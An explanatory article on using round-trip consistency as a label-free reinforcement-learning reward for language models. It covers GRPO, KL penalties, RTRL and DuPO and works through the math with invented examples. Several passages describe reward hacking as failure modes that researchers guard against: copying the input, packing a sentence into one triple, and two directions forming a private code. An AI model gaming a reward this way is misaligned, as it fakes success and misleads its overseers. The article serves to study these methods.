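# Round-trip consistency as a training signal for language models without labels

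## What is a round trip, and how can it replace labels?

Two conversions are round-trip consistent if converting something into another form and then converting the result back returns the original. The idea applies to translation between languages, to chemistry, to program code and to logic. It interests people who train language models because they can use it to score an output even when nobody has written down the correct one.

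The invented sentence "The Harrow Street clinic opened in 1987 and treats children" is easy for a person to read but awkward to store in a database. Databases of facts often use subject-relation-object triples instead, each of which states one thing about one subject. A language model that extracts triples from this sentence should produce two, one for the opening year and one for the patients. The model then writes a sentence from the triples alone, without seeing the original.

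| Extraction | Triples | Sentence that returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | (Harrow Street clinic, opened in, 1987), (Harrow Street clinic, treats, children) | The Harrow Street clinic opened in 1987 and treats children. |
| One triple missing | (Harrow Street clinic, opened in, 1987) | The Harrow Street clinic opened in 1987. |
| One relation wrong | (Harrow Street clinic, closed in, 1987), (Harrow Street clinic, treats, children) | The Harrow Street clinic closed in 1987 and treats children. |

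We can tell that two of these extractions failed, even without knowing the correct triples, by comparing each original sentence with its reconstruction. One reconstruction omits the children, and the other changes an opening to a closing.

The *forward map* $f$ turns an input $x$, here a sentence, into the output $y$ that we want to improve, here a set of triples. The *inverse map* $g$ turns the triples back into a sentence, the *reconstruction* $g(f(x))$. A *round-trip reward* is a training score that is high when the original input can be recovered from the output.

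"Inverse" is only approximately the right word here. In *CycleGT*, a system for converting between text and graphs of facts, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2020) start from the condition $x = f^{-1}(f(x))$ but concede that the one-to-one match it requires holds only approximately between text and triples. Many sentences can carry the same facts. "The Harrow Street clinic, which opened in 1987, treats children" would be a good reconstruction, but a comparison that counted matching words in order would penalize it for its wording. Anyone building a round trip therefore has to choose how to measure whether the reconstruction matches the original.

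They also have to choose what to compare. The missing triple shows up in the table because the model rebuilt one sentence from all the triples at once. *Knowledge Restoration-driven Prompt Optimization* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs almost the same exercise as the clinic example on real text, except that it restores each triple to its own sentence and has a model judge whether the source text supports that sentence. A failed check therefore identifies a particular triple as the problem. But an omitted triple produces no sentence to check, so the method leaves completeness to separate written feedback.

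### Doing without the answer key

A *label* is the right output for a given input, as supplied by a person or some other trusted source. For the clinic sentence, the label would be the two correct triples, typed in by an annotator. Ordinary supervised learning runs on such pairs. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to make a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of error, as small as possible on average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and labels:

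$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\, y)\right]$$

Labels cost money and are scarce in many fields. Guo and colleagues counted about 18,000 training pairs in WebNLG 2017, a standard collection of triples with matching text written by crowd workers, compared with 4.4 million sentence pairs in a common machine translation dataset. Chemistry has large databases of molecules without written descriptions or synthesis routes. Labeling program code often requires skilled programmers. In each case, inputs are plentiful and only the matching outputs are missing.

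The round trip does without that column. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, a method for language models that handle chemistry, write the general objective as

$$\max_{f,g} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[s(x,\, g(f(x)))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is a collection of unlabelled inputs and $s$ measures the similarity between an input and its reconstruction. In words: choose the two maps so that, on average over the inputs, what comes back is as close as possible to what went in. The output $y = f(x)$ still exists, in the middle of the trip, but the formula never compares it with a reference answer. The only reference is $x$, and $x$ comes free with the data.

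The formula also shows that when we replace a supervised loss with the round-trip score, we no longer score the triples directly. The round-trip score measures the whole trip, so the triples affect it only through what the inverse map produces from them.

In older systems, $f$ and $g$ were two separate programs. A large language model can do both jobs because it takes its task from the prompt, the instruction that comes with the input. Kong and colleagues write the two maps as the same model under a pair of inverse prompts, $f(x) = \mathrm{LLM}_\theta(x, t_f)$ and $g(y) = \mathrm{LLM}_\theta(y, t_g)$. For the clinic, $t_f$ might be "List the facts in this sentence as triples" and $t_g$ "Write one sentence that states these facts". In some of Kong and colleagues' chemistry prompts, the model fills in a blank in a reaction equation, predicting the products when the blank is on the right and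 the ingredients when it is on the left. The model needs some competence in both directions before training starts. If it can't write a sentence from triples, it will produce bad sentences from good and bad extractions alike, and the score will distinguish the extractions poorly or not at all.

A round-trip check compares the model's reconstruction with a real input, which the model did not invent and cannot alter. But the model also produces the reconstruction, so it can make a mistake when converting the input to triples, reverse that mistake when converting them back, and pass the check even though the triples are wrong.

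### From a score to a change in the model

Training a neural network on a score usually means calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the score, then adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that improves it. This doesn't work across a whole round trip because the triples in the middle are text. The model samples them as separate tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't change by tiny amounts, so this method can't trace the reconstruction's score back through them to the forward map.

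*Reinforcement learning* avoids this problem by trial and error. The model produces several outputs, each output receives a numerical *reward*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for any input. Suppose that, for the clinic sentence, the policy produces the full pair of triples 20% of the time and only the opening-year triple the other 80%, with a reward of 1 for the full pair and 0.5 for the single triple. Training draws a few samples, and if both outputs appear, the full pair scores above the sample average, so its probability rises and that of the single triple falls.

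This comparison within a group of samples is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Kong and colleagues use. Attia and Fikri (2026) also use it for languages with little translated text in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that if every sample in a group earns the same reward, the reward provides no learning signal for that input.

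Left alone, a policy will go wherever the reward is highest, including to strange places. A *KL penalty* holds it back. It charges the policy for moving its output distribution away from that of a *reference model*, typically the model as it stood before training. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

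where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference, and training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity. Attia and Fikri set $\beta$ to 0.04, and Kong and colleagues use 0.04 or 0.08.

The penalty is small for ordinary improvements. In the clinic example, if training flips the odds from 20/80 to 80/20, the divergence is about 0.83. At $\beta = 0.04$, that gives a penalty of roughly 0.03, while the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9. But if the policy settles entirely on some bizarre output that the reference model produced one time in a million, the divergence is about 13.8 and the penalty about 0.55, which is more than the reward could offset. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so this comparison is only approximate.

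A *frozen* model is one whose parameters stay fixed while another model trains. Kong and colleagues begin with two identical copies of one language model. One copy, the policy, performs the forward map and changes at every step. The other, the *frozen inverse*, scores the policy's outputs and stays fixed during that run so that the scoring standard doesn't shift as the policy trains. Kong and colleagues can later swap the roles and train the other direction. Attia and Fikri instead train a single model that translates both ways.

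### Measuring, making data, rewarding

Researchers use the result of a round trip in three ways, and the same trip can serve all three.

The oldest use of round trips is measurement. By 1990, people were using them to check machine translations into languages they didn't know. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, took the idea from software testing, where a programmer can check that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the same file, without specifying the correct compressed version. In their test, a model describes a stretch of code in plain language. They replace the code with the description, have the model write the code again, and run the program's existing tests on the result. Descriptions are limited to 128 characters, so a wordy model gains no advantage.

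A single score for the whole round trip is convenient, but it doesn't show which step failed. If the description is poor, the rewritten code will be poor too, however well the model programs. *Data Overdose?* (2025) applies a similar check to facts extracted from abstracts. It rebuilds text from the facts and compares numerical representations of the rebuilt and original abstracts. Neither check changes the model itself.

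Round trips can also supply training data. A simple way is to run many inputs through the round trip, filter out those that don't come back, and train on the rest as if a person had labelled them. Kong and colleagues built a filter like this to compare with their own method, and for molecules it kept only exact matches.

The more ingenious version creates its own training pairs. In *An Unsupervised Joint System for Text Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2019), as in *CycleGT*, the current model turns a real text into a possibly faulty graph of facts, then trains with that graph as input and the real text as target. In the clinic example, it learns to write the original sentence from whatever triples the extractor produced. Any extraction errors are in the input, and the target is clean because a person wrote it. In *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training*, Wang,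 Collins and colleagues (2023) describe the full routine. They freeze the extractor and train the writer to restore sentences, then freeze the writer and train the extractor to restore triples. These triples come from a separate set that need not match the sentences.

In that routine, only the model on the return leg is trained, because the learning signal cannot get back through the text in the middle. A sentence that exposes a bad extraction therefore improves the writer but leaves the extractor unchanged. The extractor is trained only when it handles the return leg, on other data.

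Rewarding reverses this by sending the outcome of the trip back to the outward leg as a number, so the extractor that dropped the children from the clinic becomes less likely to drop them again. Kong and colleagues train models this way to describe molecules so that a frozen copy can recover the structure from the description. *Actor as Its Own Critic* (2026) applies the approach to images. A model captions a marked region of a picture, then uses the caption as a prompt to find the region. The reward is the overlap between the region it finds and the original. Jing and colleagues instead use their round-trip score to guide the rewriting of the extraction prompt, without changing the model's parameters.

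A model is much more likely to exploit flaws in the round trip when the trip is a training reward than when it is only a measurement. Allamanis and colleagues observe that a forward model could ignore its instruction and repeat the input, which the backward model could then copy for a perfect score. They think this is unlikely in models with ordinary training, but warn that it can arise naturally once round-trip success becomes the training objective. An extractor trained this way might produce a single triple, (Harrow Street clinic, description, "opened in 1987 and treats children"), which lets the sentence be rebuilt every time but adds nothing useful to the database. Researchers add extra terms to the reward to guard against such shortcuts. Kong and colleagues add a bonus for outputs in the required format, large enough that no malformed output can outscore a well-formed one, and *Generalized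 CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026) adds checks on captions for leakage and repetition.

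## How is a round trip turned into a reward?

A round-trip score describes one output, while GRPO works from the differences between several outputs for the same input.

### One training step

Suppose the policy samples four extractions for the clinic sentence. The return leg scores each one between 0 and 1 (the scores here are invented).

| Extraction | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
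| Both triples | 0.95 | +0.35 | +1.51 |
| Opening year only | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Patients only | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.22 |
| (Harrow Street clinic, is, clinic) | 0.30 | −0.30 | −1.29 |

The last column holds the *advantage*, the number that training actually uses. For output $i$ in a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

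The mean here is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.232. Training makes the full extraction more likely, barely changes the probability of the second, and makes the last two less likely.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a less resource-intensive variant of Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network's prediction with the group's average reward. This average is rougher when the group is small, and group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, Kong and colleagues used 12, and Attia and Fikri used four.

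In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an output receives the same advantage. If an extraction contains one good triple and one bad one, training makes both more likely or both less likely. It favors the good triple over the bad one only if the good one also appears in higher-scoring extractions.

Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, they stay exactly the same if we squeeze the four scores to 0.6035, 0.6000, 0.5995 and 0.5970. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this division gives extra weight to questions whose answers vary little in correctness. With a finely graded round-trip score, a gap of a few thousandths, which may be just noise in the return leg, can change the model as much as the gap between a complete extraction and a useless one. Exact ties still provide no signal, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable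 Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the outputs were wrong. If all four extractions leave out the children and score the same, training does not correct the omission.

The policy then changes so as to increase, on average over the inputs,

$$\frac{u_1+\dots+u_G}{G}-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad u_i=\min\left(\hat{A}_i\,\rho_i,\ \hat{A}_i\,c_i\right)$$

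Here $\rho_i$ is the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and $c_i$ is the same ratio clipped to stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. *DeepSeekMath* computes this ratio token by token and averages over the output. Clipping stops a single batch from moving the model too far. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, as in Attia and Fikri, the objective stops favoring further increases in the full extraction's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its original value, and further decreases in the worst extraction's probability once it falls to 0.8 times its original value.

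The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move over the whole run only if the reference model stays fixed. Attia and Fikri replace their reference model every 16 steps, so their penalty slows the policy's movement but doesn't keep it near its starting point. Some recent recipes drop the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics problems with known answers and a rule-based checker. Dropping it seems safer there than with a round-trip reward, where the score comes from a fallible model.

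### Scoring the reconstruction

The obvious way to get the scores is to generate each reconstruction and measure its similarity to the original, but this takes a lot of compute. Attia and Fikri sample four translations of each English sentence and four back-translations of each translation, so each sentence requires 20 generated texts.

They measure similarity with chrF++, which compares short runs of characters (and, in its usual definition, single words and word pairs). It combines precision $P$, the share of the reconstruction's runs that also occur in the original, with recall $R$, the share of the original's runs that come back:

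$$\mathrm{chrF{+}{+}} = (1+b^2)\,\frac{P\cdot R}{b^2P+R}$$

where $b$ sets the weight on recall. BLEU, an older measure, counts matching runs of whole words. Character runs give partial credit when a word returns with a different ending, which helps in languages with many word forms.

Any measure of this kind can rank a wrong reconstruction above a right one. The clinic sentence contains nine pairs of neighbouring words. The reconstruction with "closed in 1987" keeps seven of them, while the harmless rewording "The Harrow Street clinic, which opened in 1987, treats children" keeps six. A score based on word pairs would therefore rank the false reconstruction higher.

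*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) scores two Chinese translations of an English sentence about the West losing touch with its Greek roots. Translated back into English, one gets a BLEU score of 82.07 and the other 16.11. The paper attributes the lower score to semantic drift, but the low-scoring back-translation still means nearly the same thing as the original. "Knowledge of Greek declined" has become "understanding of the Greek language gradually fades", and most of the other changes are also in wording.

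The choice of measure can affect training. In Attia and Fikri's experiments, forward translations improved by an average of 1.60 chrF++ points with BLEU alone as the reward, 2.47 with chrF++ alone, and 2.41 with both. Because these gains are measured in chrF++, the comparison may favor the chrF++ reward. In *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (2026), a study of speech translation without a round trip, neither reward consistently beat the other.

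Comparing embeddings penalizes paraphrase less. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists is close to 1 when the texts are about similar things. The rewording of the clinic sentence would score well, but the version with the wrong verb might too, since it is about the same clinic, year and patients.

Exact match gives no credit for near misses. It suits molecules, which chemists often write as SMILES strings, a text notation for atoms and bonds. One molecule can have several valid strings (ethanol is both CCO and OCC), so software must convert both strings to a standard form before comparing them. A bigger problem is that most attempts may score zero. Kong and colleagues found that before round-trip training, LlaSMol, a chemical language model, recovered the exact molecule from its own description only 4.1% of the time. If every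 molecule had that same chance on each attempt, all 12 attempts would fail for about 60% of molecules, leaving no training signal for them. In practice, the share is even larger because some molecules are harder than others.

### Scoring the original instead

Round-trip Reinforcement Learning (RTRL), the method of Kong and colleagues, doesn't generate a reconstruction at all during training. The frozen inverse reads the policy's output $y$, and the reward is the average log-probability that it gives to the tokens of the real original $x$:

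$$r(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\phi(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y,\, t_g)$$

$L$ is the number of tokens in the original, $\phi$ stands for the frozen parameters, $t_g$ is the prompt for the return task, and $x_{<i}$ are the tokens before position $i$.

Suppose the clinic sentence has ten tokens, and the inverse gives nine of them a probability of 0.8 with either extraction. If the extraction contains both triples, the inverse also gives "children" 0.8, and the average log-probability is −0.22. If it contains only the opening-year triple, nothing in the input suggests "children", so the inverse gives the word 0.01 and the average drops to −0.66.

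This is faster because the original is already known. A model has to write a sentence one token at a time, but it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing sentence in one forward pass, or run through the network. Kong and colleagues compared their method, RTRL, with RTMol, a 2025 system that generates the molecule and scores its structural overlap with the original. With the same hardware, base model and data, RTMol took 9 hours 14 minutes to train and RTRL took 5 hours 37 minutes.

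The likelihood score is also fairly robust to unusual wording. If the original contains an odd phrase that no set of triples could predict, every extraction in the group loses about the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes most of the loss. This doesn't work for generated reconstructions, because the inverse words each sentence afresh and some will be closer to the original by chance. The division by $L$ also cancels, since every output in a group is scored against the same original, so it matters only when the reward has a second term.

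The likelihood score also has weaknesses. The inverse predicts each token from the real preceding tokens, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions as it would in generation. A description can therefore get a good average score even if the inverse would never have rebuilt the molecule from it. The score also depends on how the molecule is spelled, because it is the probability of one particular SMILES string. Kong and colleagues note that LlaSMol was trained on standardised strings, which largely avoids the problem. Their other main model, ChemDFM, was trained on varied spellings, so they standardise molecules before evaluating it, which makes the test results fair but doesn't change the training reward.

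When an input has many good outputs, the likelihood reward favours those that the inverse can most easily undo. Kong and colleagues warn that if many molecules fit one coarse label, the policy can settle on a few "safe" ones. The reward also depends on a prompt, though its wording seems to matter little. In tests by Kong and colleagues, LlaSMol's molecule descriptions had a BLEU score (on word pairs) of 0.386 before training, 0.434 after training with a one-line return prompt, and 0.430 after training with an elaborate one that addressed the model as an expert chemist.

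### The format gate, the frozen inverse and the switch of roles

An output can make the original likely without being a valid answer. To discourage this, Kong and colleagues use a bonus called the *format gate*, $\alpha F(y)$, where $F(y)$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 if it doesn't. For molecules, the external chemistry toolkit RDKit checks the form.

Log-probabilities never exceed 0 but can be arbitrarily negative, so a weight $\alpha$ of 1 might not keep every valid output's reward above those of invalid outputs. Kong and colleagues run some preliminary training steps, record the lowest average log-probability $m$, and set $\alpha = -m$. If $m$ is −4, valid outputs receive a bonus of 4. Any valid output in the observed range then has a total reward of at least 0, while an invalid one can't exceed 0.

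The guarantee the paper describes can fail because $m$ is only the lowest value so far. If a valid output later scores −5, its total is −1, and an invalid output at −0.5 beats it.

A gate this heavy also obscures the round-trip signal for as long as the policy keeps making format errors. In a group of three valid outputs with log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the group also contains an invalid output at −0.1, and each valid output gets a bonus of 4, the valid outputs' advantages become +0.64, +0.58 and +0.52, so training reinforces the worst of them almost as much as the best.

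The gate mattered in one of the three tasks Kong and colleagues tested it on. In retrosynthesis, where the model proposes ingredients for a given product, the exact-match score was 0.323 with the gate and 0.157 without it. Scores on the other two tasks changed by at most 0.004. In retrosynthesis, the product and the ingredients are both written as SMILES strings, which makes it easy for the model to copy its input instead of proposing ingredients.

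Freezing the inverse guards against the two directions developing a private code. If both trained together on the same reward, the extractor could write "closed" for "opened" and the writer could learn to reverse it, which would earn a perfect reward. A frozen writer still interprets "closed" in roughly the ordinary way. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that models rewarded directly for self-consistency can similarly converge on predictions that agree but are wrong, such as empty masks where the model should have outlined an object. Its method avoids this by computing a consensus answer for each input before training and keeping it fixed. Freezing prevents new shared errors of this kind, but it also preserves any mistakes the two directions already share.

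When Kong and colleagues switch the roles, both copies start again from the newly trained parameters and swap prompts. In the clinic example, the first phase trains the extractor while a frozen writer scores its output. The second phase trains the writer on a collection of triples. The improved extractor, now frozen, scores each sentence by the probability it assigns to the original triples given that sentence.

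The triples needn't belong to the sentences from the first phase. For chemistry, Kong and colleagues took the two sides from two collections of patented reactions whose entries don't match. They made one pass over the data per phase and stopped after four iterations because the gains were shrinking. Training both directions this way took about 36 hours on eight GPUs. A better extractor should be a better judge, but any behavior that the first phase wrongly rewarded also becomes part of the judge in the second.

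### Hiding one part of the input

Many tasks have no usable return leg. If a box contains 3 red balls and 5 blue ones, the total is 8, but nobody can recover the question from "8". She and colleagues get around this by asking for less. Their method, DuPO, splits the input $x$ into a known part $x_k$ and a hidden part $x_u$. The model solves the full problem to get an answer $y$, then has to recover only the hidden part from $y$ and $x_k$. If $\hat{x}_u$ is what it recovers and $d$ measures the mismatch, the reward is proportional to

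$$\exp\left(-\lambda\, d(x_u,\hat{x}_u)\right)$$

In an invented example, the original problem is "A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 5 rolls. How many are left?" Hiding the 6 gives the return question, "A baker fills 4 trays with $V$ rolls each and sells 5 rolls. If $y$ are left, what is $V$?"

- The correct answer, 19, gives $4V - 5 = 19$, so $V = 6$. The hidden number comes back and the answer earns the reward.
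- A model that forgets the sale answers 24. Now $4V - 5 = 24$, so $V = 7.25$, and the answer earns nothing.

The check works here only because the model accounts for the sale on the way back. If it leaves out the sale again, it solves $4V = 24$, gets 6, and the wrong answer receives a reward.

In mathematics, the recovered number either matches or doesn't, so the reward takes two values. $\lambda$ then has no effect under GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for any two values. The reward is still noisy. In one geometry problem from She et al., the correct answer, 468, led back to the hidden number in 69.1% of attempts, while two wrong answers, 108 and 312, never did. A correct solution to that problem would therefore go unrewarded almost a third of the time.

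Some numbers are poor choices to hide. If a problem asks how many 12-seat vans 30 people need, the answer is 3, but any group of 25 to 36 people would also need 3 vans, so the 30 is hard to recover even from the right answer. Other numbers can be recovered without the answer. Suppose a class of 30 has 12 girls and 18 boys, and the problem asks how many books the boys bring if each brings 2. If we hide the 18, the model can find it by subtracting 12 from 30, so wrong answers about the books will pass.

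She and colleagues filter out both kinds. Their software replaces numbers in a problem with variables, skipping those in places like subscripts and inequalities. A model then samples a pool of answers to the original problem and tries the return question with each. They keep the return question only if exactly one answer leads back to the hidden number. They started with about 1.8 million prompts, removed duplicates to get 318,649 distinct problems, and produced 1,059,671 return questions from those. They filtered these with 32 sampled answers per problem from one model and then eight from another.

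The filter uses no labels, so it guarantees only that exactly one answer in the pool passes the check. That answer may be wrong. A problem could survive the filter if the model makes the baker's mistake in both directions.

The filter still improves accuracy. On three contest sets, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 35.8% before training, 39.5% after training without the filter and 43.1% with it. For the larger Qwen3-4B, the figures were 77.2%, 79.3% and 84.7%. The 84.7% figure is slightly doubtful because it uses a score of 73.3% on AIME25, one of the contests, but the score in the main results is 70.0%. With the lower score, the filter adds about 4 points for Qwen3-4B instead of 5.4.

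The main mathematics results cover four contest sets:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.2 | 36.5 | +6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.6 | 55.0 | +5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9 | 74.4 | +6.5 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 77.1 | 84.4 | +7.3 |

The mean gain is 6.4 points, as She and colleagues claim. I would put more trust in the direction than in the size.

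The contests have only 30 or 40 problems each, and every score for these four models corresponds to a whole number of problems solved. She and colleagues describe averaging over 32 answers per problem, which would rarely produce only whole numbers. If the scores instead come from a single answer per problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's ten-point gain on one contest amounts to three more problems solved.

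Two other experiments support the reward more directly. In one, She and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems, using the correct answers to compute the reward. By step 600, this run and the DuPO run had both reached about 35% accuracy. These problems had passed the filter, so the hidden-number check should work best on them, but in the other experiment, a run on a separate labelled dataset did about as well.

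The other experiment involved no training. The model generated several solutions to each problem, tried the return question eight times per solution, and kept the solution that most often led back to the hidden number. Qwen3-4B's average on two contests rose from 68.4% to 77.7%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rose from 20.0% to 38.7%. The check can evidently pick out better answers from those a model already produces.

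For translation, She and colleagues hide no part of the sentence. The model translates all of it back, and BLEU measures how closely the result matches the original, so these results test an ordinary round trip. She and colleagues trained Seed-X-7B-Instruct, a translation model, and tested it on 50 sentences in each of the 756 directions between 28 languages. Its score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, rose by 2.1 points, from 87.0 to 89.1, and its BLEU score rose by 1.5. Human raters put the trained model level with GPT-4o, but they didn't rate the untrained version, so we can't tell from their ratings how much the training helped. She and colleagues also collected 7,000 entries of already translated text "to support" their experiments but don't explain how they used them, so the translation run may not have been entirely free of labels.

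## When does a successful round trip show that the output is right?

A successful round trip counts in an output's favour only if right outputs return their inputs more often than wrong outputs do. Let $e$ be the forward map's error rate, $r$ the chance that the input returns from a right output, and $s$ the chance that it returns from a wrong one. Of all outputs, a share $(1-e)r$ are right and return the input, and a share $es$ are wrong and return it anyway. So

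$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{return})=\frac{(1-e)\,r}{(1-e)\,r+e\,s}$$

Suppose a model gets 60% of its extractions right ($e=0.4$) and right extractions return the sentence 80% of the time ($r=0.8$).

| $s$ | Right, among outputs that return the input | Right, among outputs that don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 86% | 27% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 56% | 86% |

With $s=0.2$ the check is useful. With $s=0.8$ it carries no information, because 60% of the extractions that pass are right, the same share as before the check. With $s=0.95$ the extractions that fail are more likely to be right than those that pass. This can happen because an extraction that pastes the whole sentence into one triple will return the sentence almost every time, while a proper set of triples sometimes loses a word.

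A successful round trip multiplies the odds that the output is right by $r/s$, where $r$ is the probability of success when the output is right and $s$ is the probability of success when it is wrong. The test can therefore be useful even when the inverse map is weak. For example, if 60% of outputs are right, $r$ is 0.08, and $s$ is 0.02, few trips succeed, but 86% of the outputs that pass are right.

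The size of $s$ depends mostly on *shared errors*, which are mistakes in the forward map that the inverse map undoes. If the extractor writes 1978 for 1987, nothing in its output leads the writer to restore the correct year, so the trip fails. But the model that omits the baker's sale in both directions passes every time.

Training also changes $s$. Suppose that out of 100 extractions, 60 are right, 8 contain a shared error that always returns the sentence, and 32 contain other mistakes that never do. Then $s$ is 8/40, or 0.2. If training corrects all 32 of the other mistakes, 92 extractions are right, but $s$ rises to 1 because every remaining mistake returns the sentence. The check was useful at the start, but it is now useless because training has removed all the mistakes it could catch. An extraction that passes is right 90% of the time, slightly less often than the 92% for an unchecked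 extraction.

Over a whole dataset, $r$ can exceed $s$ even when right and wrong outputs for the same input are equally likely to return it. Suppose half the inputs are easy. The model gets 90% of these right, and 90% of the trips succeed whether or not the output is right. On the hard half, it gets 30% right and 30% of the trips succeed, again whether or not the output is right. Over both halves, $r$ is 0.75 and $s$ is 0.375, and 75% of the outputs that return their input are right, compared with 60% of all outputs. A filter would therefore produce a cleaner dataset, but only by keeping mostly easy inputs. GRPO would learn nothing about correctness, because right and wrong outputs for the same input succeed equally often. It can help only if $r$ exceeds $s$ on the individual input.

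### The policy that the reward favours

So far the input has either returned or not. The log-likelihood reward that Kong and colleagues use is graded, and for a graded reward we can write down the policy that training aims at. For a reward $R(y)$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, a standard result gives the best possible policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

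$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the result by substituting it back. The average reward minus the penalty then equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Now let the reward be the log-probability that the inverse map gives the original, $R(y)=\log p_{\mathrm{inv}}(x\mid y)$, and set $\beta$ to 1. The exponential and the logarithm cancel, leaving

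$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p_{\mathrm{inv}}(x\mid y)$$

The best policy multiplies the probabilities from the two directions. Suppose the reference model gives a right answer a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7.

| Inverse map | Output | Reference | Inverse | Product | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the right answer | Right | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
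| | Wrong | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Favours the wrong answer | Right | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| | Wrong | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

The same procedure either rescues the right answer or nearly eliminates it, depending entirely on which answer makes the original more probable.

Other values of $\beta$ raise the inverse's probability to the power $1/\beta$. Kong and colleagues divide the log-probability by the original's token count $L$ and use a penalty weight of 0.04, so their power is $1/(0.04L)$. This is 1 for an original of 25 tokens and 0.5 for one of 50. With a power of 0.5, the right answer in the favourable case above would reach only 0.51 instead of 0.72. Long inputs therefore get a weaker correction than short ones, at least before GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

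### When the two directions already agree

The next step is an original derivation rather than a published theorem. Suppose both directions come from one coherent joint distribution $p(x,y)$ over inputs and outputs. Bayes' rule then fixes the inverse map once we know the forward one:

$$p_{\mathrm{inv}}(x\mid y)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(x)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is how often the output comes up across all inputs. Since $p(x)$ is the same for every output we compare, it drops out when we substitute this into the best policy:

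$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^2}{p(y)}$$

The formula for this policy no longer contains the inverse map, so we could have computed it from the forward map and a large set of inputs without making a return trip. Squaring concentrates probability on outputs the model already favoured, which is called *sharpening*. Dividing by $p(y)$ penalises generic outputs that would fit many inputs. For example, say the right answer starts at 0.3 and the wrong one at 0.7. If both are equally common overall, the right answer falls to 0.16. If the wrong answer is generic and comes up ten times as often, the right answer rises to 0.65.

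So a coherent model can still become more accurate, because its best guesses were often right or it was too vague before. But the return trip provides no new evidence about which output is right.

This complicates the distinction between intrinsic and external rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). Intrinsic rewards come from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its samples, and He and colleagues argue that they all end in sharpening. They class recovery of the input as external because the original text exists independently of the model, but the model still computes the score. One intrinsic reward they list is the log-probability the model gives its own output. With a frozen scorer and $\beta=1$ (and without the usual division by length), this reward leads to a policy proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^2$. For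 a coherent model, the round-trip reward leads to the same expression divided by $p(y)$.

Kong and colleagues print descriptions of molecules that show the push towards specific outputs. The untrained model described one molecule only as a triglyceride, which fits a great many molecules. After one iteration of training, the model correctly named capric acid as the acid involved, but it also called the molecule a metabolite of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which the reference description doesn't mention. After a second iteration, it no longer mentioned the bacterium but still called the molecule a metabolite. This is one of two examples they chose to show, so we can't tell from it how common the effect is.

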